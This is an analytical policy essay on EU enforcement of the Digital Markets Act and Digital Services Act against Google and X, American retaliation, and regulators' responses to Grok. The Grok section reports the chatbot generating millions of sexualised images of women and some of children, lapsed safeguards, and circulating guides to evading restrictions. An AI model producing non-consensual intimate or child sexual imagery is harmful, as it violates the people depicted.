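The fine was still late. The Commission had reportedly reached its decision as early as March, according to the Washington Examiner's *EU fines Google $1 billion over antitrust violations*. In April the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, confirmed that his government was discussing the DMA with the Commission, "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF. Officials may have delayed the fine to give those talks a chance. But Google was also testing new search layouts that spring, and a regulator under no pressure might have waited for the results.

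On 16 July the Commission issued binding instructions on two other DMA duties, set out in its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google must give rival AI services the same access to features of Android phones as its own Gemini has, and it must share search data with competing search engines. Greer called these measures forced technology transfer. In the same week Google lost its appeal against an older €4.1 billion fine over Android. The €890 million fine followed on 23 July.

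The Commission's public statements were both defiant and conciliatory. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, spoke of a "duty to defend rule of law", according to The Irish Times' *EU fines Google €890m in test of Donald Trump’s threats* (2026). But in its press release the Commission called the decisions "balanced" and praised Google for "substantial progress" in its tests. The search decision, however, records that after ten meetings and four requests for information, Google had not changed the measures it introduced in March 2024. PPC Land points out that the two accounts are compatible, because a test does not end a breach. Still, the contrast suggests that the Commission wrote its press release partly for Washington.

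It made no difference to Trump, who announced a Section 301 investigation the next day. He had threatened one after the advertising fine in September 2025, and in December an unnamed source told Accounting Today that the government was preparing one. The September fine was more than three times as large as the July one, but Trump responded to both with much the same threat. This somewhat supports Bruegel's claim that the size of a fine matters little to Washington, though two fines are too few to establish it.

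### No sign of an investigation

By the end of November, four months after Trump's post, the USTR had apparently not published the formal notice that opens an investigation. The US kept pressing the EU, but on other subjects. Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) reports that in August Washington objected to EU supply-chain laws and accused Brussels of helping China evade tariffs.

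Google, meanwhile, was preparing to comply with the search decision, either by giving rival services the same prominence as its own or by removing that prominence from its own. In early September, about two weeks before the deadline, Google said it would "degrade" its search engine in Europe to avoid fines (Washenko, 2026, *Google will 'degrade' Search in Europe to avoid EU fines*). This fits the second option, and it lets the company blame Brussels for a worse product. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, had already complained to Superville and Binkley that the law forced Google to remove live prices for hotels and flights.

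European users may well be worse off as a result, but the announcement is good for the regulator's credibility. Google had the president's public support and a tariff threat on its behalf, yet it still planned for possible daily penalties from the Commission. Google may be publicly exaggerating how much it will remove, since it has a strong incentive to make a law it dislikes look harmful.

In late September, Google appealed against the July instructions, saying that they would expose people's search histories and weaken security on Android (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). Euronews also covers the appeal in *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Going to court is the ordinary way to contest a regulator and does not depend on a home government.

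### The November tariffs

On 25 November 2026 the Trump administration proposed new Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU. The tariffs' legal basis differs from that of the July threat. The USTR (2026) found that the 14 economies had structural excess capacity in manufacturing, meaning they produce more than the market can absorb. It had opened its investigations into them on 11 March (EY, *US Trade Representative initiates Section 301 investigations into structural excess capacity*, 2026), more than four months before the Google fine.

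The proposed rate also does not look punitive. Tariffs on EU goods, including existing duties, would stay at or below 15%, the level in the EU's trade deal with Washington. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Switzerland would get the same cap, according to Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). Greer said the rates were consistent with his government's agreements. He has called a hearing for 25 January, and the tariffs cannot take effect before then.

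The EU faces this tariff whether or not it enforces the DMA. Switzerland, which never fined Google under the DMA, would pay the same tariff. In the model, the tariff therefore belongs to r0 and gives the Commission no reason to limit enforcement.

The design of the tariffs gives Washington a threat it could use later. For several countries, the low rate depends on a deal. China's rate would double from 20% to 40% if its trade truce collapsed, and India's would be 25% instead of 17% if it failed to reach an agreement. Washington could make the EU's cap conditional too, and cite digital rules as a breach of the deal. ABC News' *Trump admin proposes new tariffs on China, EU* (2026) quotes Greer as expecting further negotiations on excess capacity, and Washington could conveniently raise digital rules there.

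### Does the DMA discriminate against American companies?

ITIF makes the fullest case against the Digital Markets Act. It objects first to the thresholds, which are high enough to catch five American companies and hardly anyone else. It also objects that the Commission doesn't have to show that a gatekeeper's conduct harmed anybody, and that the company cannot defend itself by showing that consumers benefit. ITIF argues that consumers often do benefit, for example when Google puts hotel prices at the top of a results page. The search decision supports the point about harm, since it states that the Commission has no duty to investigate harm when it judges how serious a breach is.

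ITIF also objects to basing fines on worldwide turnover. A company that earns a quarter of its revenue in Europe can be fined up to 40% of its European revenue, while one that sells only in Europe can be fined at most 10%. So far this difference has been theoretical, as the campaign groups estimate that the July fine was less than 1% of Google's annual revenue in the EU. Using worldwide turnover also has a purpose, because a fine large enough to matter to a European retailer would be trivial for Apple.

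Some of the best evidence for the American side comes from Andreas Schwab, the member who steered the DMA through the European Parliament. He said in 2021 that the law should concentrate on the five largest American companies and should not include a European one just to please President Biden.

The Commission replies that the thresholds are the same for everyone and that it has also designated Booking and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. After the July fine, Ireland's ambassador in Washington told Bloomberg Television "We do not discriminate", Transport Topics reported. Booking is a weaker example than it looks because Booking.com, though based in Amsterdam, belongs to an American company. This is why Küsters counts six of the seven gatekeepers as American while ITIF counts only five, a figure more favourable to the Commission's case.

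The fact that every DMA fine so far has gone to an American company proves very little, although ITIF treats it as further proof. If the Commission had picked three of the seven gatekeepers at random, all three would have been American 29% of the time on ITIF's count and 57% of the time on Küsters's. It matters more whether the EU chose the thresholds with American companies in mind, and Schwab's remark suggests that at least one influential legislator did. But a threshold that only caught smaller firms would miss the companies that control access to customers, and most of those happen to be American.

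Research on EU merger control offers some evidence on whether the Commission favours European firms. *Is European M&A Regulation Protectionist?* (Aktas, de Bodt and Roll, 2007) studied acquisitions from the 1990s and found that the Commission was more likely to intervene against a foreign buyer when share prices suggested that the deal would hurt European rivals. *Is E.U. Merger Control Used for Protectionism?* (Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick, 2018) covered more than 5,000 mergers from 1990 to 2014 and found that the Commission was, if anything, less likely to challenge a deal with a foreign buyer. The later study deserves more weight because it is larger and more recent, but merger control is only a rough guide to how the Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act. The Commission reviews hundreds of mergers a year from companies of every nationality, while the Act covers seven gatekeepers,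 which is too few for a comparable test.

American courts have also objected to some of the same conduct. On 30 April 2025, a week after the Commission fined Apple, a federal judge in California held the company in contempt for defying an order to let developers send customers to outside offers. Epic Games, another American company, had brought the case. The judge barred Apple from charging any commission on those sales, which was stricter than anything the Commission had demanded, though an appeals court later allowed Apple to seek some fee.

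## The fine on X under the Digital Services Act

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in the first penalty under the Digital Services Act (DSA), almost two years after opening its investigation. Washington responded with visa bans, subpoenas and a court filing more than with tariffs. It says the DSA censors Americans, whereas its main complaint about the DMA is that it takes money from American companies.

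### Three breaches

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found three breaches, all dating from 28 August 2023, when the law's duties for very large platforms began to apply to X.

For more than 13 years, a blue checkmark on Twitter meant that the company had confirmed who was behind an account. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and within a week offered the checkmark for $8 a month. X kept the badge and the word "verified" but greatly weakened the checks behind them. The Commission judged this deceptive design, which the DSA bans. X replied that users knew what the checkmark now meant.

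The DSA also requires very large platforms to keep a searchable public archive of their advertisements. People had to know an advertiser's username to search X's archive, so they could not, for example, look up every advertisement about an election. The results came in a file that could take several minutes to download. Jackson and Szóka (2026) point out in *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision* that an entry might appear as many as 57 times, which made some files too large for ordinary software to open.

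The law also entitles qualified researchers to data that any visitor to the site can see, if they are studying certain risks to society in the EU. X closed Twitter's free programme for academics in the spring of 2023, charged researchers for data and turned away applicants who met the legal conditions. Its terms also barred researchers from scraping (collecting posts with their own software).

### How the fine came to €120 million

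The Commission fined X €45 million for the checkmark, €35 million for the advertising archive and €40 million for researchers' access, without giving a formula. It considered the checkmark the most serious breach because it deceived users directly, and it counted all three breaches as lasting at least 27 months. It treated the novelty of the law as a reason for leniency. X had argued that novelty should rule out any fine, but that would have allowed every platform to ignore the law until another platform had lost a case.

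The DSA's ceiling of 6% of turnover applies to each breach separately. The published text omits the revenue of X's parent company, X Holdings, but states that the three fines together do not exceed 6% of it. That revenue must therefore have been at least €2 billion in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described the fine as lower than expected.

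The fine was probably too low to deter X by itself. The €45 million for the checkmark is about €1.7 million a month, roughly what 225,000 subscribers would pay at $8 each. X had about 95 million monthly users in the EU in early 2025, so its subscription revenue there exceeded that amount if more than about one user in 400 paid. Not all of that revenue came from the breach, since some subscribers would have paid anyway for other features. The Commission also threatened daily penalties if X failed to comply, as it can under the DMA, and these gave X a better reason to change.

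### Why illegal content had to wait

The Commission opened four cases against X in December 2023, and the decision resolved three. The fourth covers how X handles illegal posts and the wider risks of its service, including risks to elections and public debate.

Fear of Washington is an obvious explanation for leaving it open. The Irish Times' *EU readies tougher tech enforcement in 2026 as Trump warns of retaliation* reports that the Commission had concentrated its DSA work on child safety, online marketplaces and fraud, where Europeans and Americans largely agree. European officials said this was partly a strategic choice because the law was so sensitive.

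In X's case, however, the dates rule out a simple version of this explanation. The Commission sent X its preliminary findings on the same three breaches in July 2024, so it had put transparency first four months before Trump won the presidential election. Transparency breaches are also easier to prove, since officials can test a search tool themselves and count the researchers a company has turned away. To win the fourth case, they would have to show that X's measures against illegal content were inadequate as a whole.

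American pressure could still explain the slow pace afterwards. X answered the preliminary findings in September 2024, and the Commission took more than 14 months to reach a decision. In February 2025 X asked for feedback on its answer, and the Commission replied two days later that it was still investigating. Part of the delay arose because Musk put X under the same parent company as xAI, his artificial intelligence company, in March 2025, and the Commission had to work out who now controlled X. But that took only one request for information, answered within three weeks, so it explains little of the 14 months.

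### Visa bans and subpoenas

Reacting to rumours before the fine was official, Vice President JD Vance complained that the EU would punish X for refusing to censor. On the day of the fine, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it an attack on all American technology platforms. Musk called for the EU to be abolished.

On 23 December, a week after the US Trade Representative threatened nine European companies, the State Department announced entry bans on five people. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner, whom it called the mastermind of the DSA and criticised for telling Musk that X had to follow the rules on illegal content. According to Velliet, the other four were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid. Rubio said he was ready to expand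 the list "if others do not reverse course".

None of the five had taken the decision against X. Breton had left the Commission in September 2024, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who signed the decision, was not on the list. The bans therefore did little to punish those responsible for this fine, but they served as a warning to the officials who would prepare the next one. Unlike a tariff, an entry ban affects officials personally, possibly years after they leave the job.

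Congress had begun earlier, and by February 2026 the Republican-majority House Judiciary Committee had extended its subpoenas to ten technology companies, according to the committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026). The committee obtained the Commission's full decision against X through one of its subpoenas. MLex's *Reasons for EU's €120m fine on X published by US House Judiciary* (2026) reports that the committee published the decision on 28 January. The Commission released its own version months later.

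The committee's Republicans called the Commission's actions a pretext and the fines disproportionate "because X permits free debate", in a post that Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026) reproduces. Publishing the decision may have hurt their case, because readers could then check these claims against it. It also gave other platforms what Fabbri calls a rare look at how the Commission builds its cases (*What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, 2026). A fine deters other companies better if they can see what evidence was enough to prove a breach, so the Commission should arguably have published the decision much sooner.

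### Does the DSA censor Americans?

The committee argues that European regulation affects speech in the United States because a platform that applies one set of rules worldwide may remove an American's post everywhere to satisfy European regulators. The committee's Republicans say that the Commission punished X for refusing to give data to "pro-censorship pseudoscientists" and that the demand for data about Americans violated American sovereignty.

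Jackson and Szóka answer that none of the three breaches concerns what anyone said on X. They think American consumer law would probably also treat the checkmark as deceptive, because X never clearly told all its users that its meaning had changed. As they read the decision, the Commission objected that X had turned away American researchers who wanted to study risks in the EU, rather than demanding data about Americans. They concede that they can't be certain, because part of the relevant passage is redacted. In any case, the data in dispute are public posts, which X sells.

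This is a good defence of the fine, and it fits Velliet's advice that the EU should stress the DSA's transparency duties. It is a weaker defence of the whole law. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)* compares the duty to remove illegal content with American laws on child sexual abuse material and copyright. But the DSA also requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and public debate, and legal posts can add to those risks. The Commission cannot make a legal post illegal, but a platform facing a fine of 6% of its turnover may remove more than the law requires.

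The decision also connects the two kinds of duty, treating X's refusal to give researchers data as more serious because researchers help uncover the risks the Commission supervises. The Republicans are therefore right that transparency can lead to later action over content, though that does not make the transparency duties a pretext. The unfinished fourth case would be a much better test of whether the Commission presses platforms to remove legal speech.

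### The Justice Department joins X's appeal

X's companies and Musk challenged the decision in February 2026 before the General Court, the EU's second-highest court. ADF International, which supports them, presents the appeal as the first legal challenge to a DSA fine in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026). On 24 September the US Justice Department applied to intervene on their side in two of the cases, T-114/26 (brought by X's Irish company and X Holdings) and T-121/26 (brought by Musk).

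The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) relies mainly on jurisdiction and company law. The department argues that the Commission asserted authority over American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction" and ignored the corporate veil, the principle that a company's owners are not generally liable for its conduct. It particularly objects to the Commission treating Musk as part of the "provider" of X. These arguments are more promising than one based on free speech, since an EU court will not apply the American constitution.

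The Commission argues in the decision that the provider is the whole economic unit that runs the service. EU competition law already presumes that a parent company controls a subsidiary it wholly owns. The Commission also cites posts in which Musk announced the paid checkmark and defended ending free access to data. It had at first counted three of his other companies, SpaceX, Neuralink and The Boring Company, as part of the provider, but it addressed the final decision only to the Irish company, two holding companies and Musk. Each of the four is liable for the full €120 million.

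The Justice Department also describes the fine as based on the turnover of everything Musk controls. That is misleading, because the Commission used this turnover only as the basis for the legal maximum and never learned the figure, which X did not provide. Musk's resources did play some part, since the Commission said a fine on a group of that size had to be significant.

The question matters more for future fines than for this one. The maximum for each breach is €120 million if X Holdings has a turnover of €2 billion, but €1.2 billion if the Commission can count a group with a turnover of €20 billion. A ruling for Musk would therefore lower the maximum fine that an owner of several businesses could face over any one of them.

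X.AI Holdings, the parent company since March 2025, has brought a third case, T-120/26. According to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the company complains that the Commission fined it without first notifying it of the objections, and for a period before its incorporation. The dates support this complaint, because the Commission sent its preliminary findings of July 2024 only to the Irish company, X Holdings and Musk. But the court could release X.AI Holdings from the fine and leave the Irish company to pay it. Similarly, the American government could win its argument about the corporate veil without freeing X from its duties.

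The judges also have to decide whether X had proper access to the Commission's evidence and whether the Commission read the three duties too broadly. X.AI Holdings argues, for example, that the Commission's reading of the ban on deceptive design conflicts with the DSA's aim of promoting free speech. The United States can take part only if it shows the court that it has an interest in the result.

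A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens and that the case against X was solid. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that he did not expect trade talks to suffer, saying "nothing will change because of a DSA case". It also reports that the Justice Department had intervened in July for another Musk company, xAI, in a lawsuit over its gas turbines in Mississippi. X's protection may therefore be partly due to Musk's own relationship with the administration, and other companies may not be able to count on as much.

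A court challenge is much less of a problem for the Commission than a tariff, because it costs European exporters nothing and European judges decide the outcome. A regulator that expects only court challenges has good reason to prepare its decisions carefully but little reason to withhold them.

### What X agreed to change

Meanwhile, X was doing much of what the Commission had ordered. In March 2026 it met the deadline to pay the fine or provide a guarantee, either of which the decision allowed during an appeal. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed payment, but Sumsub's *EU Confirms Elon Musk's X Cooperated in €120m Fine* (2026) reports only that X had done one or the other. Any payment is provisional, and the Commission would have to return it if X won its appeal.

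X also proposed changes to the checkmark that month. For the other two breaches it had to submit an action plan, which the Commission accepted in July. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), lists the main commitments. X will make its advertising archive faster and easier to search, add information about the advertisements, and let outside software query it directly. It will give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster and stop forbidding them to scrape. The announcement does not mention whether the proposed changes to the checkmark were sufficient.

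X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan. An independent audit will follow, and X must adopt any recommendations the auditors make. In June, the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had told the Commission that the audit arrangements, and therefore the plan as a whole, were insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points for X to follow.

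The Commission's decision looks lenient, and it came eight days before the Commission fined Google under the DMA, when it had an obvious reason to avoid a second quarrel. But the Commission can still impose daily penalties if X carries out the plan badly. The audit will show whether the Commission was right to overrule the national regulators.

### What the fine achieved that talks had not

Before July 2024 the Commission had sent X five requests for information and met its representatives four times. X kept insisting that it was complying with the law. Its visible concessions concerned the checkmark. It explained the new system on a help page in July 2024, the month of the preliminary findings, and displayed a banner about it from May to September 2025. It made its promises on advertising and research only after the fine.

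Publicity probably mattered less than the legal force of the decision, with its deadlines and daily penalties. On the day it fined X, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve its advertising archive, without imposing a fine. Quiet enforcement can evidently secure such changes when a company wants to settle. X denied that it had anything to fix, so the Commission had to establish the breach before it could get a plan to remedy it.

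The digital rights network EDRi, in *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), called the fine proof that the law "can bite". Other platforms have reason to raise their estimate of p for transparency duties, because the Commission fined a company whose owner had powerful friends in Washington and then obtained a plan from the company. They have learned much less about the duties on illegal content, because a fine there would provoke a stronger American reaction and the Commission had gone two years without a decision.

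## Grok's sexualised images before several regulators

On 29 December 2025, a little over three weeks after the Commission fined X €120 million, X launched a feature that let users alter other people's photographs with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. A user gave Grok a picture and a short instruction, and Grok posted the altered image on X. People used the feature on a mass scale to undress women in photographs, and some used it to undress children.

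The €120 million fine had not settled the question of illegal content, which these images raised in its least disputed form. Authorities in Asia, Europe and North America faced the same product, the same conduct and the same government backing the company, but they responded very differently.

### How many images Grok made

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised with the help of AI tools, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It judged that 101 of these probably showed children. Applying the same rates to all 4.6 million images gives an estimate of about three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children.

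Each image in the sample represents about 230 on X. Sampling error therefore hardly affects the first figure, but it gives the second a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification adds more doubt, because someone has to judge what counts as sexualised and how old a person in an altered picture looks. The estimate also doesn't show how many images were illegal in any particular country.

The New York Times (2026) instead ran 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. It estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day. This is reasonably close to the CCDH's figure, which works out at about 270,000 a day for men, women and children.

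The second estimate is useful because the CCDH is a party to the wider dispute. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, is one of the five people the State Department barred from the United States six days before the feature appeared.

### Who acted, and when X changed Grok

| Date | Authorities | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2026 | Paris prosecutors add the images to an existing investigation of X | |
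| 3 January | | Grok's account admits "lapses in safeguards" |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain itself | |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok | |
| 9 January | | X answers Ofcom, and limits Grok's image generation on X to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
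| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X announces that Grok will stop editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing |
| 26 January | The Commission opens an investigation under the DSA | |
| 3 February | French police search X's Paris office | |
| 17 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission opens an inquiry | |
| 7 May | The Paris prosecutor hands the case to investigating judges | |
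| By 14 October | Ofcom tells X about gaps in its age checks | X closes the gaps |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon sue X and SpaceX | |
| 2 December | The EU's ban on nudification tools begins to apply | |

X made both of its main changes in the first two weeks of January. The DSA investigation, the search in Paris, the Irish inquiry and the lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon came later, so they can explain the changes only if X anticipated them. By 14 January X had faced bad publicity, the two blocks, Ofcom's deadline and investigation, and a formal notice from the Indian government (described in Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*). X introduced the first restriction on the day of Ofcom's deadline, and the second two days after Ofcom opened its investigation and within four days of the blocks.

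This sequence does not prove that any regulator caused either change. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that Grok's account had admitted the problem two days before Ofcom contacted X, and X also had to think about advertisers and private lawsuits. Nor can the timing separate London's influence from Jakarta's, because X applied the 14 January restriction everywhere. The only difference between countries, which *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* mentions, was that Grok would also refuse to generate images of real people in bikinis or similar clothing where such images are illegal. X plainly fitted that restriction to national law, but legislators deserve more credit for it than regulators do.

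The change that X made by October is much easier to trace. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that officials found accounts without proof of age could sometimes see pornography behind X's age gate. They told X, which fixed the problem immediately, and Ofcom then set that part of the case aside without making a finding. This quiet enforcement inside a public investigation worked quickly, but on a side issue, since Ofcom accepts that the gaps were not directly related to the reports about Grok.

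### What the restrictions left out

When X limited the feature to paying users, people could still make such images for free on Grok's own website, according to Futurism (2026). After the second restriction, the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample were still publicly visible on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which reports Wired's findings, adds that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly.

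Musk's companies tightened Grok most on X, where regulators had the clearest powers. British law restricts what Ofcom can do about standalone chatbots, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. The companies may have tightened Grok more on X because they feared regulators, but also because everybody could see the images there.

### How Washington reacted

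The €120 million fine had led to entry bans within three weeks, but no tariff, sanction or entry ban is known to have resulted from any of the proceedings over Grok's images.

The sharpest American threats were against Britain, in the week when its ministers were discussing whether Ofcom might have X blocked. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, threatened a bill to sanction Britain if it blocked X, and Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, declined to rule out any response. Musk accused Britain of wanting to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). But David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, said that Vice President JD Vance had agreed with him that the images were unacceptable. The Americans seem to have objected more to blocking a whole platform than to investigating the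 images.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, apparently without drawing an American threat. They left the rest of X available, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* describes both blocks as temporary. Their example may be useful to a government that wants to act within days, because blocking a single feature stops the harm without a finding of breach, and the government can lift the block once the company makes changes. But other companies learn little about what the law requires, because nobody has published any reasons.

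France met more resistance. In April, according to press reports, the US Justice Department refused to help the French investigation, which it regarded as an attempt to regulate free expression through criminal law. Besides sexualised images of women and children, the investigation covers Holocaust denial by Grok and the promotion of far-right content on X, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). The department's objection fits those two subjects better than it fits the images.

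Child protection has thus drawn less retaliation than the DSA's transparency duties did. This is unsurprising, since in May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. But the comparison is not yet fair, because the strongest American reactions to European enforcement have come after a fine, and none of the foreign regulators in the table has yet fined X over these images. If one does, the risk of retaliation (r1 in the model) may prove higher than it has appeared in 2026.

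### Authorities inside the United States

The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed the November lawsuits. One defendant is SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and now the parent company of his AI business (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). The states argue that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Both attorneys general are Democrats, so their suits don't indicate the White House's view. But the suits make it harder to present the foreign cases as an attack on American companies, because two American states are making much the same complaint.

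xAI has gone to court too. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first case against a user. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that the company was meanwhile facing suits that put the responsibility on xAI.

In the documents for its stock market listing, SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, Clubic reports. That is almost four times the fine on X. The figure presumably includes private lawsuits, which no government can simply call off, and a company selling shares has good reason to disclose more risk rather than less. Even so, SpaceX does not seem to expect Washington to remove these risks.

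### Where the European cases stand

Ofcom's investigation is still open. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which it said would let it finish sooner, and promised another update before the end of the year. It had not yet issued a provisional notice, which sets out what the regulator thinks a company did wrong. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, has also opened an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

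The European Commission's case is also open, with no finding announced. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two main issues. One is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including illegal content and violence against women. The other is whether X first sent the Commission a special risk report, as the DSA requires when a new feature has a critical effect on a platform's risks. The Commission also extended its December 2023 case to cover how X recommends posts.

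Ireland's Data Protection Commission, X's lead authority under the GDPR, is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using people's photographs in this way, designed the feature with data protection in mind, and assessed the risks first. It has apparently not announced a decision. This inquiry is separate from the Commission's work on the data used to train Grok. It is also separate from an investigation into X's age checks that Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened on 8 September. The regulator's *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (2026) announced that investigation as the first under the code.

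The French case could have the most serious consequences for individuals. When two members of parliament reported the images, prosecutors cited an offence that carries two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to ma.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. Musk ignored a summons for questioning on 20 April. In May the prosecutor asked the investigating judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, the stage before a possible trial. If they fail to appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

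At the end of August, Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was still calling for Musk's formal investigation, this time in a book due out on 2 September (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk*). In Schelling's terms, Brousse has tied her own hands, because dropping the case would now be embarrassing. Musk's lawyers may also be able to use the book to argue that the prosecution is personal.

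### The case for taking time

Eleven months after the images appeared, no European authority has announced a finding against X over them. Ofcom defended its pace from the first day, calling the investigation a matter of the highest priority but saying it had to be "legally robust" (Ofcom, 2026). The law requires Ofcom to send X a provisional decision with its evidence and consider the company's reply before making a final decision.

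X's appeal against the DSA fine shows that it will use any procedural mistake. A regulator would lose more credibility if a court annulled its Grok decision two years later than if the decision came six months late. X also stopped the worst of the conduct on its platform within about two weeks, so a finding now matters mainly for deterring the next company, and for that purpose a sound decision is worth waiting for.

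Ten months is not long by the Commission's standards. It opened a DSA case against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). A regulator that did not fear Washington might well be just as slow, so under the model a delay of this length should hardly change a firm's beliefs.

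These arguments justify a slow final decision better than the lack of a quick remedy. In a letter to a House of Lords committee on 6 October, Ofcom's head of online safety, Griffiths (2026), conceded that asking a court to block a site or cut off its payments is not a particularly speedy process. Ofcom can start it only while a breach continues, and needs about as much evidence for a temporary order as for a full one. A company can therefore escape this sanction by changing its product as soon as an investigation begins, although it can still be fined for its earlier conduct. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom issue interim orders to companies in urgent cases. The Commission already has such a power under the DSA but has apparently not used it over Grok.

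### A test of the whole Digital Services Act?

Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the Commission's case matters far beyond one chatbot. Hardly anyone disputes that child sexual abuse material is illegal. If the Commission can't secure meaningful consequences here, while the US administration is pressing it to scale back enforcement, companies will not expect it to act over disinformation or addictive design.

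Vergnolle also found what looks like strong evidence of a breach. The DSA requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but X did not mention Grok in any of its three reports so far. In one of them, it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included all three variants of Grok because each is either part of X or a system related to it, though X could reply that Grok is a separate service from another company.

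The Commission could probably decide this part of the case early, as it did with part of its first case against X. It would have to establish whether X sent a report on Grok before launching the feature, which is a matter of record, and whether X was required to send one, which is mainly a question of law.

Calling the case "make-or-break" is half right. If the Commission drops it or lets it drag on for years, firms should conclude that the Commission will yield to American pressure on almost any issue, because Washington objects least to enforcement over images like these. A fine would be much weaker evidence that the Commission will stand firm. Even a timid regulator might punish a company over sexualised images of children, so firms would still not know whether the Commission would act over election posts or hate speech, where it could expect a far angrier American response.

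### The new ban on nudification tools

While the case was pending, the EU changed the law. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate or alter realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Breaches carry the Act's highest fines. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, companies that offer image generators in the EU need adequate safeguards against such use, such as abuse detection.

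The ban was part of a package of amendments to the AI Act that Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, steered through the European Parliament (Irish Legal News, *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*). The EU wrote the ban and brought it into force before the Commission had announced any finding under the old rules. Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. The ban's wording partly supports that doubt, because many users had Grok put women in bikinis, and a picture of a woman in a bikini may not show "intimate parts". The DSA's duty to reduce risks does not have this gap, because it covers violence against women and harm to people's well-being more generally.

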